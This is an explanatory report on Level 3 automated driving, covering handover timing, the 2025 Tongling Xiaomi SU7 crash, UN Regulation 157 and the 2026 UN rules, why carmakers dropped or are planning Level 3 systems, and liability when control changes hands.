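De Winter and colleagues doubt that a car's sensors can reliably see 233 metres ahead, the distance required for even a 7-second budget at 120 km/h. The camera in the earlier example supports their doubt, since a stopped car 361 metres away would cover only 11 pixels of its image and the software needed 60. A camera with twice as many pixels across and a narrower view of 30 degrees would raise this to about 37. Better sensors can extend the range, but the software still has to determine reliably whether a distant object is in the car's own lane.

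They also ask why a car that can reliably detect an obstacle 233 metres ahead should hand over to a person instead of braking. The argument for braking is persuasive when the obstacle is a stopped vehicle. At 130 km/h, a car needs about 111 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second. A car that recognises the stopped vehicle from 150 metres away can therefore stop by itself, but it could give a driver only about 4 seconds to take over.

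A takeover request makes more sense for limits that the car can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway or a forecast of heavy rain. Slowing down also gives the driver more time. A car that brakes gently from 130 km/h, at 2 m/s², covers 261 metres in 10 seconds instead of 361 and slows to 58 km/h.

### The Tongling crash of 29 March 2025

A fatal crash in China shows that a fast response can achieve little when the warning comes late. A Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province, with its Level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot, switched on. Zhu reports in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* that roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side, behind barriers. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire. Three university students died, according to Shen's *Xiaomi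 SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which Carscoops gives in most detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to brake |
| 22:44:25 | The driver steers 22 degrees left and applies 31% braking |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and applies 38% braking |
| Shortly afterwards | The car hits the barrier |

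News reports agree on the order of events, and both KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* and TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025) give the speed at impact as 97 km/h. The reports differ more on timing. KrASIA reports that the driver took over within a second of the warning and crashed three seconds later, while TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports that the crash came no more than three seconds after the warning. Together with the timeline, these accounts place the impact between two and four seconds after the warning. All of these figures come from Xiaomi, so the agreement between reports does not confirm them independently.

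The two-second uncertainty matters a great deal. At these speeds, if impact came two seconds after the warning, the car would have been about 60 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. If impact came after four seconds, it would have been about 120 metres away. The table below estimates what would have happened if the driver had braked at 7 m/s² from the first input, one second after the warning.

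| Time from warning to impact | Distance at the warning | Result of full braking after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60 m | Impact at about 92 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | Impact at about 54 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | The car stops before the barrier |

The driver took over in about one second, much faster than the average in the meta-analysis. That would have been an excellent result in an experiment that measured only reaction time, but in that second the driver also had to recognise a closed road at night and choose between braking and steering. The first input combined moderate braking with a sharp turn. At 116 km/h, a 10-second warning would have been needed 322 metres before the barrier, which probably requires a map that includes the roadworks or a system that recognises the signs and cones leading up to them.

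An attentive driver could also have used those signs. According to Fortune (2025), Xiaomi's initial report mentions earlier alerts, issued because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. But the published timeline does not show where the driver was looking. The crash led Chinese regulators to tighten their rules on driver assistance (OECD, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations*, 2025).

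## How does a Level 3 car hand control back?

The driver in Tongling had only a few seconds between the warning and hitting the barrier. A Level 3 car has to keep driving while the person gets ready to take over, and stop by itself if they don't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this must work for automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and opposing traffic is physically separated. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h.

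### The states of a handover

| State | What starts it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Each new start of the engine | Leaves all driving to the person |
| Active | The driver switches it on and all conditions hold | Does all the driving and checks that the driver is available |
| Takeover request | A limit, a fault or an unavailable driver | Keeps driving and strengthens the warning within 4 seconds |
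| Manual driving | An input that the car accepts | Stops steering and controlling speed |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | No accepted input after at least 10 seconds, or a severe failure | Slows to a stop with its hazard lights on |

The car may activate the system only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, a self-check has passed and the data recorder works. Manufacturers can add their own conditions. Van der Ploeg and colleagues list more than 30 from BMW's manual for Personal Pilot, the Level 3 system on the BMW 740d. The car must be in a motorway queue at less than 60 km/h, on a dry road, with mobile reception and enough washer fluid, and the driver must not be wearing gloves. If a required condition lapses, the car generally has to issue a takeover request, so a request can come when the driver sees nothing wrong on the road. This may partly explain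 why the Dutch driving assessors in the previous section searched for a hazard when they could not see the reason for a takeover request.

While the system is active, the car checks that the driver can respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, it issues a takeover request. It also gives a warning if it has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. After 15 seconds of warning, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds without a takeover request, and the car then waits at least 10 seconds more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The delay is less alarming than it sounds because the car is still driving itself. A driver absorbed in a book would pass these checks, and the regulation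 is meant to allow this.

The takeover request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. If the car is moving, the request must include a vibration or similar physical cue within 4 seconds. The car must also switch off entertainment on its built-in screens. It cannot do this on a phone or tablet in the driver's hands, although handheld devices slow takeovers.

The driver can end the request by taking hold of the steering wheel, and the car hands over control once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It counts drivers as attentive if they are looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors. This test is better than a touch of the wheel alone, but still imperfect. Pressing the brake or accelerator switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel.

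### Three handovers at 130 km/h

The regulation treats a limit known in advance differently from one the car detects on the way. For a planned limit, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during a 10-second request. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the maximum for a minimal risk manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres, so the request must start at least 524 metres before the exit.

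For an unplanned limit, such as heavy rain, the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also match its speed to the distance over which its sensors still work reliably. Suppose the rain suddenly cuts this distance to 90 metres, for which the regulation allows 100 km/h. If the car slows at 2 m/s², it needs about four seconds to reach that speed. Meanwhile, it might be unable to stop for an obstacle at the edge of that range.

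The car has to act by itself when a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as a situation where braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a crash. If a vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle 120 metres away, the car would reach it in 3.3 seconds at constant speed. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would first touch the controls 22 metres from the obstacle and, even with full braking, would hit it at about 114 km/h. If the car brakes by itself at 7 m/s² after half a second, it stops 9 metres short of the obstacle.

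| Time | Planned: motorway exit | Unplanned: heavy rain | Imminent collision: obstacle at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Request starts, 524 m before the exit | Request starts and car begins to slow | Car detects the obstacle |
| 0.5 s | – | – | Full braking starts, 102 m away |
| 4 s | Stronger warning by now, 380 m away | Stronger warning by now, at 101 km/h | Speed down to 42 km/h |
| 5.7 s | – | – | Car stops 9 m short |
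| 10 s | Minimal risk manoeuvre can start, 163 m away | Minimal risk manoeuvre can start, from 100 km/h | – |
| 17 s | – | Car stops, 392 m after the request | – |
| 19 s | Car stops at the exit | – | – |

The last two rows apply only if the driver never responds. A real car would probably brake more gently than 4 m/s², so it would need to issue the planned request earlier.

De Winter and colleagues asked why a car that can detect a distant obstacle should hand over instead of braking. Regulation 157 is largely consistent with their implied view that the car should brake. It requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any permitted operating speed, and sets minimum detection distances accordingly.

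| Top speed of the system | Minimum detection distance ahead | Time to cover it | Distance covered in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 167 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.7 s | 222 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 361 m |

A car that meets only these minimums cannot give 10 seconds' notice of a stationary object ahead. It can give the full 10 seconds for limits identified from a map, a weather report or a check of its own equipment. The requirement to stop for stationary vehicles goes well beyond what Ford expected of the Mach-E at high speed and at night.

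All three timelines start when the car detects the problem. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, but its perception can still fail. In one required self-check, the system confirms after each start that its sensors have detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance. This can reveal a weak or misaligned sensor, but it does not show that the software will recognise a stopped car.

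### Why the car needs backup systems

A 10-second takeover request is useful only if the car can still drive for those 10 seconds, even when a fault in the car caused the request. In a Level 2 car, the driver is the backup and, if the power steering fails while they are holding the wheel, can usually still turn it by force. A Level 3 driver may have both hands on a tablet, so the car has to keep steering until the driver takes over.

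On the gentle motorway bend from the earlier example, with a radius of 1,750 metres, a car that lost its steering at 130 km/h and ran straight on would start to leave a 3.75-metre lane after about 1.6 seconds. The car therefore needs a second means of steering that takes over almost at once. It also needs a second means of braking, because a brake fault would otherwise leave it unable to stop. The steering, brakes, sensors and computers all depend on electricity, so two steering motors connected to a single power supply could fail together.

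Regulation 157 sets out what the car must still be able to do after a failure and leaves the design to the manufacturer, so it does not require duplicate parts. The loss of a single sensor does not count as a severe failure unless something else is also wrong, so the car must keep driving with its remaining sensors during the takeover request. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the system no longer meeting all the requirements in that case.

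The regulation also has a clause on errors that occur when nothing is broken, which is the closest it comes to covering silent failures. Under this clause, a single perception malfunction "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer must explain to the approval authority how the design achieves this. The clause uses "should" instead of the stronger "shall" found in most of the regulation, perhaps because nobody can guarantee that outcome.

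### Stopping in a live lane

If nobody takes over, the car may stop in a motorway lane and become the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. The danger is limited if the system works only in queues at up to 60 km/h, as BMW's does, because the traffic behind is already moving slowly. The danger is much greater at 130 km/h.

The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The car then has to monitor traffic behind it as well as ahead. Suppose it has slowed to a speed *v* and another vehicle is approaching in the next lane, faster by Δ*v*. The gap it needs is

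Δv × B + Δv²/(2A) + v × C

where *A* is the hardest braking it may impose on the other driver, *B* is the time before that driver starts to brake, and *C* is the smallest time gap allowed between the vehicles. In an ordinary lane change, *A* is 3 m/s² and *C* is 1 second. In a minimal risk manoeuvre towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, *A* rises to 3.7 m/s² and *C* falls to half a second. If the car has slowed to 80 km/h, the other vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h and *B* is 0.4 seconds, the required gap falls from 60 metres to 43. The regulation thus accepts more inconvenience and some extra risk for the other driver to get the car out of the way.

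A car that can change lanes may still have no safe place to stop. There may be no hard shoulder, traffic may leave no gap, or the fault may affect the rear-facing sensors. The car then stops in its own lane. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that this can comply with the regulation and still lead to a rear-end crash. It is probably still safer than driving on without adequate sensors, particularly if the car slows gradually with its hazard lights on, so that drivers behind it have time to respond. Once stopped, the car must not move off without input from the driver, and the system stays unavailable until the engine is restarted.

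### What the car records

Every car with such a system must carry a recorder that shows whether the person or the system was driving. It logs:

- each activation, and each deactivation with its cause
- each takeover request with its cause, such as a planned limit, an unplanned one, a fault or an unavailable driver
- the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, and the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre
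- severe failures, detected collisions and any driver input that the system reduced or ignored.

Each entry carries the date, the software version and the time, accurate to within one second. This should settle many disputes over responsibility, including whether the driver had taken over before the crash, which Tesla's redacted crash reports leave open. But one second is coarse for analysing a takeover, as the uncertainty over the Tongling crash shows. The list also omits where the driver was looking and what objects the software had detected. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle and never brakes, the recorder may contain no entries between the system's activation and the collision.

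### Mode confusion in cars with both Level 2 and Level 3

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about which system is active or what it is doing. It is a serious possibility in the BMW 740d because the car offers hands-free driving at two levels. The driver must watch the road in Assisted Driving Mode Plus (Level 2) but not in Personal Pilot (Level 3).

Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is more dangerous than the reverse, because the driver may stop watching the road when nobody else is responsible for noticing what the car misses. A driver who mistakes Level 3 for Level 2 just watches the road unnecessarily.

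Studies of simpler systems, reviewed by van der Ploeg and colleagues, suggest that such mistakes are common. Endsley (2017) drove a Tesla Model S for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and steering was just below the one for the indicators, so she sometimes made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes. Wilson and colleagues (2020) found that some drivers believed a Tesla was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving entirely by hand. They often realised their mistake because of a researcher or the car's odd behaviour rather than the display. None of these incidents became dangerous, but the drivers were taking part in studies and had reason to pay attention.

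Regulation 157 reduces one source of confusion by banning an automatic switch from Level 3 to Level 2. When the driver takes over, the car must end its continuous control of steering and speed, though it may fade out some corrective steering and must keep emergency braking available. The driver therefore does not have to work out how much help is left, but they must resume all the driving when they know least about the traffic.

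### TNO's tests of a BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO investigated whether an approval authority could detect mode confusion before a car goes on sale. The Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering adding human factors to its approval process. The researchers analysed the communication between car and driver using the SOTIF approach from ISO 21448, a method for finding hazards in systems that are working as designed.

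The researchers first used the 740d's manual to diagram its modes and the transitions between them. For each transition they studied, they listed every signal that had to pass between car and driver, and considered how the sender might fail to transmit it or the receiver might miss or misunderstand it. They then drove the car near Düsseldorf to test the transitions that looked most confusing. They found three problems.

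The car switched from hands-on to hands-free Level 2 only when the driver let go of the wheel. Before that, the display showed only that the hands-free mode was ready. The manual wrongly implied that the car switched by itself when conditions allowed, so a driver who had read it carefully could still be wrong about which mode was active.

Personal Pilot had been on for only a few seconds when the queue ahead sped up and the car told the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor with his hands resting lightly on the wheel, but the car did not respond until he gripped the wheel.

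The car was following Regulation 157, under which pressing the accelerator ends Level 3 driving only if the driver is holding the wheel. The rule makes sense because a car that handed over after a press of the pedal alone might have nobody steering it. But pressing the accelerator was a natural response to a gap opening ahead. TNO suggests that the car could have prompted the driver to grip the wheel as well, which would fix the problem without weakening the rule.

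The car was travelling at about 25 km/h towards roadworks when its display showed a vague warning that Personal Pilot was "ending soon". The warning had no countdown, and the driver took it as an early reminder. The takeover request then came suddenly, with a sound and flashing lights. He responded promptly because he happened to be watching the road. TNO argues that a driver using a phone might have missed the first message or assumed there was more time.

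These observations come from a few drives in one model, so they cannot show how often owners become confused. Other test drivers took back control without difficulty when the traffic gave them no reason to use the pedals. The accelerator problem appeared only because the queue happened to move at the wrong moment, and TNO acknowledges that its tests probably missed other triggering conditions. TNO also did not calculate how likely any of these problems was to cause a crash. The method looks most useful for finding design faults cheaply, before a larger study measures how much they matter.

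### The regulations adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, covering both driverless cars and cars that need a person as a fallback. Their technical requirements are closely aligned. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China.

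As of early December 2026, neither set of rules had changed what carmakers must do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework was expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice for Regulation 185 on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will then apply in every member country that has not opted out.

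The global regulation was added to the UN's register on the day of the vote. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, supported it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle rules. The regulation has no direct force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, but can decline if it gives a reason. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027.

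Regulation 157 relies largely on fixed numbers and tests. The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also have an audited process for managing safety, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform on the road. The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. No single set of speeds and distances would suit both a robotaxi in a city and a car on a motorway, but this approach can cover both. It also gives more weight to the judgement of the manufacturer and of the authority that assesses the safety case.

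The new rules call the person who must take over a "fallback user". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a safe, controlled state such as a stop.

Some details of the handover appear less settled than in Regulation 157. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed several amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would require the car to:

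- strengthen its warnings if the person is not responding as expected
- switch off entertainment that it provides when the handover starts
- reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, with the option of increasing it again if the car becomes unsafe
- abandon the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the person is not ready in time.

Regulation 157 already requires the first two and a stop if nobody responds. The car must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds and normally give the driver at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. Another proposal would clarify that an advance notice does not start the handover, so the driver's time would not begin with a message like BMW's "ending soon". A separate British paper found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching method of assessment, so authorities could judge the same handover differently.

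Regulation 157 remains in force alongside the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. A manufacturer could then choose which of the two regulations to follow. Neither yet fully covers cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3, and the working group has listed transitions between automated driving and driver assistance as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

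## Why have some carmakers dropped Level 3 while others plan it?

UN rules allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but the fastest system that German buyers could order worked only up to 95 km/h. Both German carmakers that sold Level 3 have since dropped it from their flagship saloons, while other carmakers are preparing systems for 2027 and 2028.

### The first Level 3 cars

Honda was the first carmaker to offer Level 3. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with Traffic Jam Pilot, which could take over driving in expressway queues once the car slowed below about 30 km/h. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot, at up to 60 km/h, in December 2021 (DW, *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*). BMW's Personal Pilot followed in March 2024.

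| System and country | Top speed | Main limits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot, Japan | About 50 km/h | Congested expressways | Lease only, 100 cars |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h | Motorways; at 95 km/h, right-hand lane behind another vehicle | From €5,950 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some freeways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather | $2,500 a year |
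| BMW Personal Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h | Divided motorways; no rain, roadworks, toll plazas or temperatures below 3°C | €6,000 at launch |

Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) said drivers could use the system at up to 95 km/h in flowing traffic across the whole 13,191 km autobahn network. But heise online's *Autonomous driving* reports that the car must follow another vehicle, which takes away much of that freedom. This requirement probably makes the driving easier, since the vehicle ahead has just covered the same stretch of road. BMW's system was slower but had the advantage of working in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*.

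Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the facelifted S-Class. BMW confirmed in March that the facelifted 7 Series would lose Personal Pilot. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, never sold its system. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025), the company presented the technology as ready for use in February 2025 and had shelved it by August, but would not call the programme cancelled.

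The situation had not changed by mid-November 2026. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), an overview of automated driving in Germany, lists new hands-free Level 2 functions from both companies but no Level 3 system currently available on either flagship.

### The plans for 2027 and 2028

Ford plans an eyes-off system on affordable electric models from 2028, and Honda also has Level 3 plans, according to Reuters' *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving* (2026). Honda said in January 2025 that its system would first work in motorway traffic jams, and that software updates would later extend it to more conditions.

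GM will introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. In October 2026 it added its big pickups and other large SUVs to the plan without giving a date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) describes a motorway system with cameras, radar and lidar, plus duplicate steering, braking and power. GM's mapped network covers about 600,000 miles of road, but only a few US states currently permit eyes-off driving.

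China gave its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025, to one model each from Changan and Arcfox. The approvals allowed speeds of up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing and up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Designated fleet companies ran the cars. A second batch of approvals was being prepared in October 2026, when Volkswagen received a permit to test in Hefei, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen wants to put Level 3 in Chinese customers' cars in the second half of 2027 (Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*). China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

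TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported on 3 December that BYD's permit covers road tests only. A senior BYD executive has said commercial use will start in 2028 at the earliest. Headlines about Chinese permits can therefore make Level 3 seem closer to sale than it is.

### What the companies said and what outsiders infer

Mercedes gave two reasons. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers when a better one was two or three years away (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). The company also told the trade publication WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which requires it to win approval state by state.

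BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, attributed the decision to demand that was "not at a stage where we could be profitable", the enthusiast site BMWBlog reported. A spokesperson had earlier cited limited customer benefit as well, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis told reporters there was "limited market demand" for a technology that was "ready to be deployed", in a statement that the news site EVMagz prints in full. The three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters also mentioned high costs and technological challenges, though such challenges are hard to reconcile with Stellantis's claim that the technology was ready.

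Outside analysts offer explanations that no company gave. The market research firm S&P Global stresses liability, cost and slow regulation. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

| Reason for withdrawing | Companies that gave it | Others who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Little benefit to the driver | Mercedes, BMW | S&P Global |
| Weak demand | BMW, Stellantis | Reuters, on Mercedes |
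| Cost or profit | BMW | Unnamed sources, on Stellantis |
| US regulation | Mercedes | – |
| Handover safety | None | TechInsights |
| Liability | None | S&P Global |

The effects of narrow operating conditions and weak demand are hard to separate, because a system that drivers can rarely use is worth little to them. Suppose an American commuter drives 240 days a year and can use Drive Pilot for 15 minutes each day. The $2,500 subscription then buys 60 hours of use, at about $42 an hour. If the system also worked at full motorway speed and covered 45 minutes a day, the price would fall to about $14 an hour. The commuting times are invented, but they show why poor sales of a traffic-jam system are weak evidence about demand for a faster one. Neither German company has published how many customers bought the option.

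Laws are only part of the reason Level 3 systems work in such limited conditions. They kept Drive Pilot to two American states, and S&P Global notes that few European countries have written the 130 km/h limit into national law. Germany has, but Mercedes still reached only 95 km/h there and expected to need until the end of the decade to reach 130, so the remaining gap is presumably technical.

Development costs are harder to recover when few people buy the system. Developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, according to a McKinsey industry survey cited by Reuters. That is roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that can also handle city streets. At $6,000 a car, a carmaker would need 250,000 buyers to recover $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of hardware. Carmakers cannot easily find that many buyers for an S-Class or a 7 Series, which may be why GM wants to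 put Level 3 in its pickups and Ford in its cheaper models.

Handover safety is a weak explanation for the withdrawals. Mercedes is working on another Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would be an odd choice if it had decided that handovers were unsafe. A company's silence about the problem is little evidence either way, because it would be reluctant to admit to it. Liability is also a weak explanation, because both companies already faced it when they launched their systems. By 2026, however, they had seen the sales results and had begun making cheaper Level 2 alternatives. BMW's Level 2 system for the iX3 allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h and costs €1,450, about a quarter of the launch price of Personal Pilot.

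Safety probably did influence the original design of these systems. Limiting them to low speeds, dry roads and times when there is a vehicle ahead makes it easier for the car to cope while the driver gets ready to take over. But these limits also gave customers few chances to use the systems. The handover problem may therefore have contributed indirectly to carmakers dropping them, though no company has described it that way.

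On this reading, the carmakers disagree less than it seems. Those that withdrew dropped a traffic-jam feature on luxury saloons, while those with plans mostly aim for motorway speeds and larger sales. BMW, the most cautious, will return only when it sees a profit. It is still unclear whether the faster version will be profitable. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the supplier Bosch, told Reuters that nobody knows if Level 3 "ever makes financial sense".

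### The case for skipping Level 3

Google gave up on cars that share the driving with a person before anyone had sold a Level 3 car. In 2012 and 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. In 2017 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, told reporters that the footage showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in at least one case, falling asleep, in cars travelling at up to 56 mph. Google dropped the feature and set out to build cars that would never need a person to take over.

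The testers' job was to supervise, so the experiment is most directly evidence against Level 2. But Krafcik also reported that people who had stopped watching found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them, which is relevant to Level 3. The takeover studies described earlier support him. Krafcik has not changed his mind, and told Reuters that for carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

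Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, argues that a car capable of Level 3 already does most of what Level 4 requires, because it has to detect that it needs a person, warn them and keep driving until they are ready. He estimates that this takes six seconds or more, during which a car at 60 mph travels at least 160 metres. He therefore wants regulators to aim for Level 4 in a set of conditions wide enough to be useful. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving cars at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the German news agency dpa that the two levels are about equally demanding technically, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung.

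Reaching a safe stop without help is still hard, though, and the car must be able to do it even on a motorway bridge with no hard shoulder. A company can exclude such places, but that again narrows the conditions in which the system can be used, and narrow conditions made the first Level 3 systems hard to sell.

GM now describes its own project in Smith's terms. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, in a remark that Walford quotes from The Drive. Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that do not, and he wants GM to go straight to the second kind. Yet reports from 2025 described a car that would still need its driver for exit ramps. Anderson's description is fair if the car can always get itself to a safe place when the driver does not respond at the ramp, but the car would be Level 3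 if it sometimes had to stop in a live lane because nobody took over.

### The case for Level 3

The main attraction of Level 3 is that it frees up drivers' time, which hands-free Level 2 systems do not do because drivers must still watch the road. Doug Field, who leads Ford's electric vehicle and software work, told Reuters that eyes-off driving can start saving people time "immediately" and affordably, whereas private buyers cannot yet get a car that drives the whole journey. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that the analyst Sam Abuelsamid expects drivers to be more willing to pay once they can look away from the road.

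Supporters also expect companies to learn gradually. A carmaker can start on motorways, see how its duplicate brakes and steering hold up in ordinary use, and then add other roads. However, I expect companies to learn more about perception from supervised cars. There are far more of them, and when an attentive driver brakes for something the car missed, the braking leaves a record of the miss, which a Level 3 driver who is reading can't provide.

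The strongest safety argument for Level 3 is that it does not rely on the driver to catch failures the car does not notice. UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to handle emergencies itself, including a stationary vehicle ahead, but a Level 2 car has no such duty. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes will offer American drivers hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. Those drivers will have to catch whatever the car misses. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes's newer Level 2 technology lacks the full backup systems that Level 3 needs. Replacing Level 3 with a faster supervised system therefore gives drivers more help on more roads, but makes them responsible for failures the car does not notice, even though they may not be watching the road.

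### Who is liable when control changes hands?

Liability can mean punishment for an offence or payment for the harm, and the two do not always fall on the same party. In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash. In 2020, prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

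Tesla fared worse in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case about a Level 2 system. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, with his foot on the accelerator. He settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

In August 2025 a federal jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and a third on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

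One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and this case is unusual because the driver was pressing the accelerator. But the verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver of a Level 2 car admits to being inattentive. In the Tempe case, only the human supervisor faced a criminal charge.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle criminal liability in advance. It protects the person at the wheel of a car that is driving itself, called the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives. The company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator for its driving instead. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car issues a takeover request, the protection lasts until the time allowed for the handover runs out. The person then counts as the driver again, whether or not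 they have responded.

This fits the difference between a detected limit and a silent failure. A user-in-charge who is reading when the car misses a stopped lorry has broken no driving law, because they received no request to take over, but one who ignores a clear request may have. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so courts have not tested it yet.

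In Germany, a car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes even without being at fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays first. In the United States, a law journal article that Reuters cites found responsibility for Level 3 crashes unclear. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is therefore too simple.

Responsibility for a crash is hardest to judge in the seconds around a takeover. Suppose a car requests a takeover, the driver grips the wheel five seconds later, and the car hits a barrier one second after that. The driver was formally in control but may have had no way to avoid the crash. A court would have to decide whether the car should have warned earlier or braked by itself, and the data from the car's recorder may not be enough to answer that.

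### Does liability keep capable cars at Level 2?

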